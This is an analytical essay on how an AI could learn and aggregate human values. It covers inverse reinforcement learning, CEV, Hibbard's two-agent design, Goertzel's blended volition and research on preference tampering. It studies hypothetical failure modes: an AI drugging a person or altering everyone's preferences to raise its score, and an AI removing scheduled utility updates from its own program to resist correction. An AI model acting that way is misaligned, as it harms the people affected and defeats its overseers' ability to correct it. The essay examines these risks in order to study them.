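Hardly anyone would object to assuming that Ann doesn't spend her life doing the opposite of what she wants, and this assumption rules out the mirror image. It is much harder to decide which of her odd choices are mistakes and which are tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles in which many people violate the independence requirement. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If Ann violated the requirement in these gambles, one team could treat her choices as a bias and another could treat them as a preference about risk. The teams would infer different utility functions even if they agreed about everything she does. Researchers can therefore use explicit assumptions to recover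 a usable utility function, but those assumptions don't make it canonical.

Economists and computer scientists who infer rewards in practice usually assume that people choose well apart from some randomness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes a model of route preferences trained on 110 million Google Maps trips. The model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The assumption works well there because travellers mostly choose sensible routes. It is less convincing for decisions about careers, children or the future of humanity.

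Even if we knew exactly how people make errors, their behaviour would leave some ambiguity about their reward functions. Suppose we add 7 points to Ann's reward when she enters the woods and subtract 7 when she leaves by the far gate. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, every complete walk has the same total as before, so we can't tell from watching her whether the change is right. But if the council opens another exit, the altered function might let her keep the 7 points by leaving that way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows more generally that if someone chooses by the exponential formula from the previous section, and the observer knows how each action changes the world, her behaviour determines her reward function only up to changes of this kind.

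Observers can narrow down the possible utility functions by watching people in different environments. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses this method but also aims for something weaker than the exact reward function, because even infinite data is generally not enough to recover it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a limit on people's errors instead of a formula for them. The observer declares how far each person may fall short of the best choice and keeps every reward function on which their choices stay within that limit. If Ann never loses more than 2 points by taking the wrong route, her walks show that the trees are worth between 2 and 12 points to her, instead of the 4 to 10 we would infer if she always took the best route. With several people, the method keeps only the functions that fit all of them, which makes sense when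 they are imperfect at the same task. If we applied it to Ann and Ben's choices about the field, it would leave functions on which the park and the housing are almost equally good, though neither Ann nor Ben thinks so.

These methods don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Any tight limit on how badly Ann chooses already rules out the explanation that she always chooses the worst option, but her behaviour can't show that the limit is correct.

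### Keeping several possible functions

An AI could also keep all the plausible functions, give each a probability and maximise the expected score. Judging by her walks in the earlier example, the trees were worth about 5.4 or 9.5 points to Ann, depending on how reliably she chose. If these values are equally likely, the AI should send her through the woods whenever that adds less than about 7.5 minutes. It would sometimes choose the worse route, but if either value is right, the mistake would lose her at most about 2 points.

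Averaging works here because the two candidates are similar and both measure value in minutes. If Ann mainly values loyalty on one account and pleasure on another, the AI needs a common scale before it can average them. This is the same problem as comparing Ann's utility with Ben's, but within one person. And if the AI gives equal probability to a reward function and its negative, every action has an expected score of zero, so it needs some assumption that makes one of them more likely before it can choose between actions.

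Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further danger. Suppose an AI could drug Ann so that she spends her life pressing a button. The AI is 99% sure that this life would be worth 0 to her, but it sees a 1% chance that she values whatever she does under the drug, which would make the life worth 2,000. Leaving her alone is worth 10 either way. Drugging her has an expected score of 20, so the AI does it. Bounding the scores would help, but a designer who relies on the AI's uncertainty about Ann's values still has to make sure that it can't raise its expected score by making an unlikely theory of those values easy to satisfy.

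### Different routes of reflection

Extrapolation is meant to correct people's mistakes without replacing their values. Carlsmith says this would be easy if humans had a slot in their heads with a utility function written in it. An AI could give Ann more information and check that the function stayed the same. He assumes that humans have no such slot, so on ideal preference theories the process of reflection has to determine what they value. Designers therefore can't choose a process by checking whether it preserves those values.

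In another of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he is allowed to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. He can consistently hold any two of these beliefs but not all three. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third.

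Giovanni might easily have reached a different conclusion. If he first hears a powerful argument that distance doesn't matter, he may conclude that he has to donate. If he first hears a defence of people's right to spend their own money, he may look for a difference between the cases and find one. Either way, he then judges the other argument by what he has already accepted. Both versions of Giovanni have heard the same arguments and hold consistent views, yet they disagree about the suit. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, a forum post on extrapolating human values, raises the same worry about simulating people's reflection, which is that the order in which they see things might lead them to very different but equally legitimate conclusions.

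The direct evidence is limited. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed people's assessments of their own values. But nobody has followed a person through anything like the reflection that CEV requires, and enough reflection might remove or increase such differences.

More information doesn't obviously solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it a revelation. If "full information" includes the novel, an AI that extrapolates her values will arrive at egoism. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light in intricate patterns. The ordinary Carlsmith can't understand why and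 would prefer happy puppies. He has no obvious way to tell whether the other version has discovered something wonderful or gone mad.

Letting people choose their own process of reflection, as Yudkowsky wanted, may not settle which process to use. Giovanni's present wishes may conflict or not cover the case, and finding out what he would choose after reflection already requires a process of reflection. Carlsmith concludes that people can decide to give some of their hypothetical selves authority, but can't rely on those selves to tell them what to value.

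An AI could instead simulate Giovanni's reflection in many orders and act only on what nearly all the resulting versions of him accept. It might find that almost every version would save the drowning child but that they disagree about the suit. To get a complete utility function, the AI would have to weight the versions, and the result would depend partly on which orders it had tried.

### Convergence at a high level of abstraction

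*How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* suggests that people's values may converge even if they disagree about details. Someone who loves pizza and someone who loves seafood both want tasty food. At a high enough level of abstraction, most people might want the same thing, such as human flourishing. The post argues that abstract descriptions have fewer possible states than detailed ones, so many different preferences will become the same preference when we translate them into abstract terms.

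In a comment, the author illustrates this with six possible worlds. Two people prefer any of a, b and c to any of d, e and f, but one likes a best and the other likes c best. With numbers added, their utilities might be:

| | a | b | c | d, e or f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza lover | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Seafood lover | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

If we call worlds a, b and c "good food" and the other worlds "bad food", both people have the same abstract preference. They would both be happy enough if an AI picked one of the good worlds at random.

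If each 8 is replaced with a 1, both people still prefer good food to bad, so the abstract utility function stays the same. But the pizza lover now finds c almost as bad as d. The abstract function doesn't show whether the remaining conflict is trivial or enormous, so the AI has to go back to the detailed preferences to find out.

A critic in the comments made a similar point with a flatworm. Both the critic and the flatworm prefer the critic's ideal world, the current world and the flatworm's ideal world to worlds that someone has deliberately made bad for both of them, but the critic wouldn't be happy enough in the flatworm's ideal world. The author replied that the critic would be quite happy there compared with the deliberately bad worlds, and that a more detailed model would allow compromises, such as leaving the flatworm a cubic mile. That is a reasonable way to share the world, but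 it is a bargain between different values.

The two also disagreed about where abstractions come from. The critic thought that people with different values might group the same worlds differently. The author thought that the structure of the world determines which summaries work, as when a cloud of particles is really two bodies in orbit. Even if the author is right, agreeing that a, b and c belong together doesn't determine how to rank them.

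The post also acknowledges that some people are sadists or want everyone dead, so it claims convergence only for most people. That convergence could still give an AI a good reason to avoid futures that almost everyone would hate, but it wouldn't settle whether the AI should build Ann's park or Ben's housing. If people's most abstract values don't converge either, the post proposes multiplying everyone's utilities and maximising the product, which means using a welfare function after all.

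## Averaging the answers of simulated people

A perfect prediction of Ann's behaviour would not determine her values, but it would include what she says when someone asks how satisfied she is. Averaging needs only answers like this, so the AI has to predict what people would say about each future but doesn't have to explain their choices with a utility function.

### The forum version

In the 2012 design from Dolores, the AI adds up each simulated person's satisfaction over time, on a scale with fixed ends, and chooses the future with the highest average total. Adding satisfaction over time favours long lives. Ninety years at 0.5 come to 45, while fifty years at 0.8 come to 40. Dividing each total by the length of the life would rank the shorter life higher.

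Dolores suggested asking people how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) their satisfaction lies from the average. If the average is that of their own future, accurate answers will average to zero in every future, and the AI will have no reason to prefer one future to another. The question needs a fixed reference point, such as the average satisfaction of people today.

One commenter thought the hard part was designing a test that captures what matters to people, and that the proposal treated this test as a black box. Another imagined an AI that keeps everyone in a well-protected vegetative state, responding to any stimulus by reporting the highest happiness allowed. Dolores relied on a veto to prevent this. The AI shows the model of the present Ann her future self and asks whether that person is a valid continuation of her. If she says no, the future self's answer counts as zero.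 The veto would probably stop the vegetative future, but the result then also depends on whether the future person is still Ann, a question that a commenter considered too confused for anyone to answer.

Another commenter asked why an AI that had built a model of a person would need to interview it, and suggested that the AI could instead find the reasoning that leads the person to reject wireheading and apply it directly to futures. Dolores replied that a neural network can reproduce a system's behaviour and is easy to question, even if nobody can explain its particular outputs. Interviewing a model therefore has an advantage over the extraction methods, which all need some account of what goes on inside a person. However, when a model gives a wrong answer, nobody may be able to find out why.

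The simulations may also be a moral problem. A model that answers as Ann would in every situation may itself be a person, and the AI has to run it through terrible futures to learn how bad they are.

### Hibbard's two agents

In 2012, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out a mathematical design with the same core. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* starts from the problem that only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned them. Hibbard's solution uses one agent that learns without acting and a second that acts on what the first has learned. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives a fuller version and calls the agents π_model and π_act.

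The learning agent receives a history h, which is a record of actions and the observations that followed them. It looks for the computer program q that best explains this record:

λ(h) = the q with the highest P(h | q) × φ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the actions in h. φ(q) is the probability the agent assigns to q before seeing any evidence, and λ(h) is the selected program. In the 2012 paper, each extra bit in a program's length divides φ(q) by four.

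Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. A program that lists those three outputs produces them with certainty. But if this second program is two bits longer, its φ is one sixteenth as large, so the shorter program scores higher, at 0.128 to 0.0625.

The record must include actions so that the model can predict how people respond to them, but letting the learner act would be dangerous. So Hibbard has many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate talks with one person and never with another surrogate, so that none can build a model of society. The learner watches these conversations and people's other activities for a period its designers choose, then reports its model of the world.

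Hibbard proves that the learner can't gain by reporting a false model. Its score depends only on q and on a record completed before it starts to compute, so nothing it reports can change the score. The proof doesn't show that the highest-scoring program can predict people's answers about futures unlike anything in the record. The surrogates are also a weak point. The 2012 paper describes them as safe AI agents of human-level ability, so somebody would have to know how to build such agents before the first stage could begin.

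The acting agent then uses the model to question simulated people. The designers list the set of people, D, and d is any one of them. The symbol z′ stands for a possible history of the modelled world up to some future moment. At that moment, the agent asks the simulated d to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, which also puts everyone's answers on one scale.

The model involves chance, so d might answer in several ways. Each z″ is a continuation of z′ in which d answers within a time limit. The answer is w(z″), and the probability of that continuation is P(z″ | z′). With Σ standing for a sum over all such continuations, d's expected answer is:

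u_d(z′) = Σ P(z″ | z′) × w(z″) ÷ Σ P(z″ | z′)

Suppose the simulated Ann says 0.9 with 60% probability and 0.4 with 20% probability, and otherwise doesn't answer in time. The formula adds 0.9 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.2 to get 0.62, then divides by 0.8, the probability that she answers in time, to get 0.775. This ignores the cases in which she doesn't answer, which is reasonable if she was just slow but inflates the score if she was too distressed to speak. Simulated parents or guardians answer on behalf of young children.

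The score of the future z′ is the plain average of these expected answers, where |D| is the number of people:

U(z′) = Σ u_d(z′) ÷ |D|

This time the sum runs over everyone in D. The agent can't be sure which z′ it is heading for, so it weights each U(z′) by its probability given the record h. The result is u(h), the utility of having reached h. To choose an action, the agent also looks further ahead:

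v(h) = u(h) + γ × the highest v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

Here v(h) is the value of h including everything that may follow, and ha is h with one more action, a. After that action, the agent expects observation o with probability ρ(o | ha), and o extends the record to hao. The sum covers all possible observations, and the agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later scores. If γ is 0.9, a score 100 steps ahead has almost no weight, but if γ is 0.99, it has 37% of the weight of an immediate score. Hibbard wants γ close to 1 so that long-term consequences count.

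An agent that maximises the ratings of future people might alter those people, so his final version instead shows a simulation of the future to a model of each person as they are at the start.

### Three people and a road

Suppose that the AI can build a bypass, which would run past Carl's bedroom window, or leave the traffic where it is. The three people affected give these expected answers:

| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Average |
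|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: build the bypass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Y: keep the old road | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

The AI builds the bypass. Carl loses 0.4, more than either Ann or Ben gains, but together they gain 0.5. The plain average has no added weight for how badly off Carl ends up, and Hibbard later gives low ratings extra weight.

The totals are also close, at 1.8 for X and 1.7 for Y, so if the AI has overestimated Ann's rating of the bypass by more than 0.1, it has made the wrong choice by its own standard.

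### The case for asking

Hibbard accepts Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion that people can't write down their values accurately. But people react to situations all the time, and a model can predict their reactions to far more situations than any person could consider. He compares this with machine translation, in which programs that learned from large amounts of human language translated better than programs built on linguists' rules.

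The comparison is encouraging about learning in general, but a translation program can learn from competent people's translations, and no similar collection of correctly rated futures exists. Hibbard relies instead on long observation, and points out that old friends and married couples can predict each other's tastes. But they mostly predict tastes in restaurants and films, and much less often in worlds that neither of them has seen.

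In elections, voters have to predict what a policy will do as well as decide whether they want it, and they predict badly. His scheme also relieves them of this task, because the AI makes the predictions and the simulated people only judge the results. No official has to interpret an ambiguous rule about what is good for Carl, because the simulated Carl judges how good a result is.

Hibbard acknowledges that nobody could compute the equations exactly with the resources of this universe, so a real system would have to sample possible histories and use simplified models. He also acknowledges that looking at a simulated life is less informative than living it, and that the system would be very intrusive because it would have to watch everybody closely for a long time.

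### Averaging as a filter for noise

People rate things inconsistently, but Hibbard expects an average over a large population to act as "a sort of low-pass filter" that removes the erratic part of their answers and keeps the steady part.

He is right if the errors are independent, meaning that one person's error doesn't help predict another's. Suppose each of 10,000 answers is typically off by 0.2. The typical error of the average is then 0.2 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.002, so the AI could easily tell apart two roads with averages of 0.60 and 0.57.

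If all 10,000 people share a bias of 0.1, the average is also off by 0.1, and asking ten million people wouldn't help. A bias that adds 0.1 to every future is harmless because it doesn't change how the futures rank. But if simulated people overrate anything that looks new by 0.1, the AI will build a bypass that should have scored only 0.50. Several of the inconsistencies Muehlhauser and Helm describe are shared biases, since a change in wording tends to push many people in the same direction.

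Even a slight tendency for people to err in the same direction makes the average much less accurate. If the correlation between any two people's errors is only 0.01, the typical error of the average in this example rises tenfold to 0.02, and adding more people, however many, can't bring it much lower.

The AI's search for the best future makes shared errors worse, because it favours futures that people overrate. Suppose it compares a million equally good futures, with errors that follow a bell curve and differ from one future to the next. If the typical error of the average is 0.002, the winner's score will be about 0.01 too high, which hardly matters. If the typical error is 0.1, the winner's score will be almost 0.5 too high, or nearly half the scale.

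Researchers have tested the idea of a filter on systems that people can build. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, worked with a non-profit that distributes donated food. They collected about 100 choices between pairs of recipients from each participating donor, recipient, volunteer and employee, and trained a model of each participant. When a donation arrives, the models rank the organisations that could receive it, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The models correctly predicted about 90% of the participants' pairwise choices.

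Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the true ones. The Borda count does well. It gives an option no points for each voter who ranks it last, one point for each who ranks it second to last, and so on, which amounts to averaging its positions. If two options are far enough apart in the true count, the probability that prediction errors will reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. A large family of rules based on majority votes between pairs of options has no such guarantee. This supports Hibbard's choice of an average, but the proof assumes that errors in the models of different voters are independent.

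Evidence from real consultations is mixed. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained language models on Brazilian volunteers' choices between policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of volunteers gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. But Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, used data from four consultations with more than 90,000 participants and a million votes, and found that two models can be about equally accurate for individuals and still differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of opinion. Predicted votes could strengthen or weaken support for different positions, or change the ranking of positions by support, which wouldn't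 happen if errors reliably cancelled out.

Some systems average the numerical settings of everyone's models into one model and consult only that. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) cites evidence that this can give minorities too little weight, and instead proposes querying each model separately and applying a voting rule to the answers. Hibbard also asks everyone separately, but this doesn't protect minorities unless the rule that combines the answers does. If each person's rating is a weighted sum of a future's features, averaging the ratings gives the same score as averaging the weights first.

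### Extinction and small risks

In the 2012 paper, Hibbard admits he can't prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. But he argues that every sane person gives human extinction a value close to the minimum, so the average will be too, and no action the agent takes to raise its utility will cause extinction.

This works if the AI knows that an action would kill everyone and it has a better option. But actions usually have uncertain results, and the AI maximises the expected score. Suppose one option is a safe world that people rate 0.79. The other carries a one-off 1% risk of extinction, which everybody rates 0, and otherwise leads to a world that people rate 0.80. The risky option has an expected score of 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.792, so the AI takes it.

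In general, if the safe world is rated s and the better world r, the AI accepts any risk of extinction below 1 − s/r to get the better world. In this example the limit is 1.25%. For an improvement from 0.6 to 0.9, it is one in three. The limit stays the same even if almost everyone is horrified by extinction, because nobody can rate it below 0.

These ratings don't show that the people who gave them would accept the gamble. The AI asked the simulated Ann to rate futures from 0 to 1, and she may have given 0.80 to a world that seemed slightly nicer without considering what she would risk for it. Her ratings would show this if they were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices between gambles. A person whose utilities for three outcomes were 0, 0.79 and 0.80 would by definition accept a 1% risk of the worst outcome to move from the second to the third. The AI could ask Ann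 about gambles instead. Her answers would then be relevant to the decision, provided that she and her model can think sensibly about a 1% chance that everyone dies.

### Whether learning values is the hard part

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) argued about these claims by letter from April to July of that year. At the time, Muehlhauser headed the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of advanced AI. Hibbard thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic. He argued that people learn what their friends value, so a machine clever enough to threaten humanity should be clever enough to learn what humans value. He worried more about an AI that knew the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly well and dominated everyone else for its owners' benefit.

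Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". An AI might understand exactly what people want and have no reason to provide it. He also doubted that anyone knew what it meant to tell an AI to learn human values and satisfy them. That instruction leaves open who counts as human, whether "values" are signals in the brain or the result of reflection, and how to combine different people's preferences.

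The two-agent design does give the AI a motive, because the learned model becomes part of the utility function the second agent maximises. It also answers all three of Muehlhauser's questions. The humans are the people on the designers' list, their values are the numbers their models output, and the design combines those values by averaging them. These answers are precise enough to program, but Hibbard chose them, and nothing the first agent learns could show that they are right.

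In the letters, Hibbard then argued that reasonable people give human extinction "maximal" negative value, so the AI's utility function would too, even if the designers had handled the other problems imperfectly. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death. He added that some philosophers would welcome a painless extinction because it would end suffering, and that a powerful AI might follow any instruction about keeping humans alive in a disastrously literal way. Hibbard changed "maximal" to "nearly maximal" and replied that people who want to die usually see no other way out of their troubles, and that a powerful AI would find them another.

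The philosophers would have little effect on an average. If one person in a thousand rates extinction 1 and everyone else rates it 0, its score is 0.001. A more serious difficulty, raised in Muehlhauser's last letter, is that people would hate many futures in which they survive. In one of his examples, the AI satisfies every human value except novelty and fills the solar system with tiny minds that replay a single wonderful experience until the Sun explodes. In Hibbard's final design, a model person explores only a short stretch of each future before rating it, so this one might get a high rating.

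They ended the exchange without agreeing on how hard the technical problem was. Hibbard thought the hardest part was hatred between groups, since some people want others dead or subjugated. He suggested that removing such wishes from the AI's utility function might take "semantic surgery". By 2015, he was inclined to trust the general population more than any fixed set of rules, though he acknowledged that the Nazis had come to power in a democracy.

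### Coherent aggregated volition

Two years before these letters, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a different kind of averaging in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). He wanted to keep the spirit of Yudkowsky's CEV without the extrapolation, because he thought most people would be extremely wary of a machine that overruled their choices and told them what they really wanted. In his version of the story about Fred, Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and an AI that extrapolates his volition leaves the marriage out. Goertzel thought working this out for himself was part of being Fred.

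His method compares people's goals and beliefs where Hibbard's compares their ratings. A "gobs" is a goal and belief set, which need not be consistent. The designers choose a measure of the distance between any two of these sets, and a program then searches for a new set that does well on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, so a short description is enough to state it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
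- There is evidence for its beliefs.

The AI takes the resulting set as its goals. The second and fourth criteria allow it to depart from what most people think, for instance when a popular belief is false.

Goertzel lists many details designers would have to settle, including how to weight the criteria and what kind of average to use. Suppose two people want no park on a ten-acre field, and a third wants the whole field to be a park. Minimising the average distance from people's wishes gives no park. Minimising the average squared distance gives a park of about 3.3 acres, and using much higher powers brings it close to 5. Goertzel sees having these choices as an advantage, and suspects that CEV would involve just as many if anyone wrote it out precisely.

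Goertzel also had some experimental evidence against improving people's views step by step. In a program for reasoning with uncertain beliefs, he repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very far from the original set, even when a consistent set was close by. He recognised that this is only an analogy for human reflection, but it is a reason to search directly for the nearest consistent view.

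The method searches for a compact set of values close to everyone's. A forum critic in *A review of proposals toward safe AI* overlooked this when complaining that the method takes in people's wishes for the death of other groups unmodified, and so "destroys the world". *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) discusses Bob, who often longs to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out the killing because of Bob's aspiration. Goertzel's method would leave it out because few people share the wish and it doesn't fit a compact summary of human values. If most people shared it, the method might well keep it. Goertzel had considered counting only the views people hold in a reflective mood, which would exclude passing rages but not settled hatreds.

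By 2012, Goertzel and Pitt thought that readers were mistaking the method for an average of people's views, so they renamed it "coherent blended volition". A blend combines the essential parts of each view into a new whole, and each person has to agree that it keeps enough of their own view. They also wanted people to do the blending themselves, with help from the internet. They modeled this on a method that negotiators used in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail. Consulting real people avoids the errors of simulated ones, but real people can't discuss in such detail each of the millions of futures that an AI might have to compare.

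## Whose judgement is averaged when people and preferences change

The averages so far cover a fixed group of people who each rate a future once. But a future lasts decades, during which people change their minds, have children and die. An AI that can choose between futures can also influence these changes, some of which raise the average without making anyone better off.

### Adding up a life

Ann's ratings over her life add up to more for 80 years at 0.7 than for 40 years at 0.8 (56 against 32), but the shorter life has the higher average. An AI that maximised her average would also favour an earlier death over a slow decline. If Ann has had 70 years at 0.7 and could have another ten at 0.6, the extra years would lower her average to just under 0.69, so the AI would favour her dying at 70, even if she would have enjoyed being 75.

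Adding up the years' scores, as Dolores proposed, favours long lives too much instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, no year can lower the total, so the AI would prolong a painful death to gain a few more years at 0.02. It would also prefer a thousand years at 0.06 to the 80 good ones, because the totals are 60 and 56. On a scale from −1 to 1, bad years can lower the total, but someone has to choose the zero point, as with the newcomers to the ten-person town.

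Hibbard's acting agent scores moments instead of lives, and its discount on later scores can reverse the result. Suppose it scores each year once and counts the years after Ann's death as zero. If each year has 99% of the weight of the year before, the long life totals 38.7 and the short life 26.5. If each year has only 90% of that weight, the short life totals 7.9 and the long life 7.0.

Designers could avoid this arithmetic by asking Ann to rate each life as a whole. They would then have to choose the age at which to ask her, because at 20 she may care less about a long life than at 79.

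### Changing people instead of the world

In 2007, a user of a utilitarian web forum asked whether changing people's preferences would be much easier than changing the universe. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* applies this question to a superintelligent AI. If the AI adds up the utilities of everyone who ever exists in a given future, it might kill everyone alive today and create people who are easier to satisfy. It might also just persuade us to be happier with things as they are.

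Suppose that the AI choosing between the bypass and the old road has another option, M, which alters people so that they are delighted with whatever they have. For simplicity, the ratings of the two road plans stay the same over time:

| | Average rating by people as they will be | Average rating by people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| X: build the bypass | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y: keep the old road | 0.57 | 0.57 |
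| M: alter everyone | 0.95 | 0.10 |

If people's future selves judge, the AI chooses M. This is preference tampering, and it can happen even when the AI's predictions are correct, since the altered people really would report 0.95. One commenter on Wei Dai's post thought there were probably strong limits to how far anyone could persuade people, so the result wouldn't be a disaster. Another replied that the AI would then modify people physically.

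Counting only the preferences of people who exist when the AI makes its decision rules out M, but Wei Dai pointed out that it makes the AI inconsistent over time. Suppose today's residents give the park an average rating of 0.7 and the housing 0.4, and the AI expects newcomers to have the opposite preferences in twenty years. If the AI keeps its goal, it will eventually build over the park. Today's residents prefer the park, so the AI prevents this by rewriting its goal now to count only their preferences, even after the newcomers arrive.

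Wei Dai doubted that a utilitarian would want the whole future to depend on the people alive at some arbitrary time. A commenter was less worried, because many people alive now care about future people. Future people would then have some protection, but only as much as present people want to give them.

Another commenter thought that only a badly programmed AI would freeze its goal, because a function that changes over time is different from today's function held constant. An AI that scored each moment by the preferences of the people alive at that moment would indeed have no reason to freeze anything, but it would again gain by altering those people.

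Wei Dai also considered Robin Hanson's approach, which includes people who lived in the past, will live in the future, or could exist but never will. The approach needs a way to weight possible people. If all logically possible utility functions have the same weight, they cancel out, like a reward function and its negative.

### Present judgement and periodic updates

Hibbard's final design prevents tampering because people's present selves judge the future. The AI connects two copies of its model of the world, one for the present and one for the future, so that the present Ann can explore the future. Changing the future Ann can't raise the score, because the AI doesn't use her judgement, and M gets only 0.10. Hibbard compares this to a man holding a syringe who thinks about life as an addict. He knows he would neglect his health, family and work, and he refuses the drug because he cares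 about them now.

If the AI kept using the same judgements forever, however, it would run the world on outdated values. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern our world today. So he has the AI periodically relearn its model of the world and people's values, then redefine its utility function. He accepts that this is risky but thinks it would be riskier for the AI's goal to differ greatly from what people value.

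The AI may resist these updates because it chooses its actions to maximise its current utility function, and an update would make it pursue something else. Like Wei Dai's AI with the park, it may calculate that removing the update from its own program would score higher by its current standards. Hibbard proves that an agent would never choose to change its utility function if it had unlimited computing power and the world could affect it only through what it observes. The designers therefore have to impose the change on an AI that has a reason to prevent it.

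Hibbard's proposed solution is an agent that learns from its own record which actions led to high scores. The score for each action comes from people as they were just before it. The agent therefore learns to predict regular updating too, and its goal no longer conflicts with its program. But the record also includes periods after people's values changed, so the agent could learn that changing those values leads to high scores.

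He adds a filter to deal with this. For each action, the agent compares how people before and after it would rate the same stretch of history. M fails and counts as scoring zero, because people rate the altered life at 0.10 beforehand and 0.95 afterwards. In the strictest version, an action fails if ratings are higher at any later time. A looser version uses the average change, so an action that lowers ratings by 0.2 one year and raises them by 0.1 the next would pass.

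The filter would also block a lot of education. If music lessons teach people to enjoy concerts that used to bore them, those people will rate the same years more highly afterwards, just as the victims of M do. Hibbard has no proof that the agent would keep to its designers' intentions, so he suggests estimating the probability that it won't and finding ways to reduce that probability.

### Asking whether the future person is still you

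Dolores's veto would let the present Ann reject the Ann who has undergone M, but everyone else's answers would still count. If 30% of people accept their altered selves, M averages 0.285 and loses to the bypass. If 70% accept them, M averages 0.665 and wins, although the other 30% would regard it as the end of themselves.

The commenter who wrote the top reply to Dolores argued that the test had to ensure that future people don't have bad preferences. But the whole proposal was meant to solve the problem of telling good preferences from bad ones. Dolores answered that the test required no value judgement, since it checked only whether the other person was a valid continuation.

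The commenter then argued that if someone can veto a wireheaded version of himself because he doesn't want to be wireheaded, a racist can veto a version of himself who is no longer racist. The test could compare core personality traits instead of values, but we expect those to change too if people live for centuries. Dolores was willing to let the racist have his veto, and asked whether the commenter would rather build their own morality into the machine. Dolores also suggested giving the simulated people access to all the facts the AI knows, so that nobody could be racist out of ignorance. With that addition, the test relies on what people would accept if they knew more, so averaging now includes some extrapolation.

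The result also depends on which earlier selves have to agree. If each version of Ann needs the approval of only the one just before it, the AI can change her completely in a thousand small steps. Dolores later proposed that all of a person's past versions must agree. That would prevent this gradual change, but it could also let Ann's five-year-old self veto the person she is at forty.

### Choosing among one person's selves

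*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. In the paper's framework, a person's "cognitive state" includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's state.

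In one of their examples, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The ordinary Bob scores each exposure at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100, or 100 in total, when the Bob of each moment is the judge. Here is how the eight rules treat a Bob who starts out with ordinary views:

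| Rule | Who scores each moment | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at that moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step |
| Initial | Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at that moment, but the AI may not change how he develops | Leaves him alone |
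| Myopic | Bob at that moment, with later moments ignored | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | The version of Bob that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that the AI could bring about | Leaves him alone |

Most of the rules protect Bob here, but they have other faults. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, then under the initial rule the AI keeps him one, and converts him again if he somehow recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help, because the converted Bob will ask it to keep acting the same way.

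The initial rule can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. An AI that serves his initial preferences turns him into a poet and keeps encouraging him forever, while he scores every step at −10. Hibbard's use of present judgement has the same weakness if the present Derek rates an unhappy poet's life highly.

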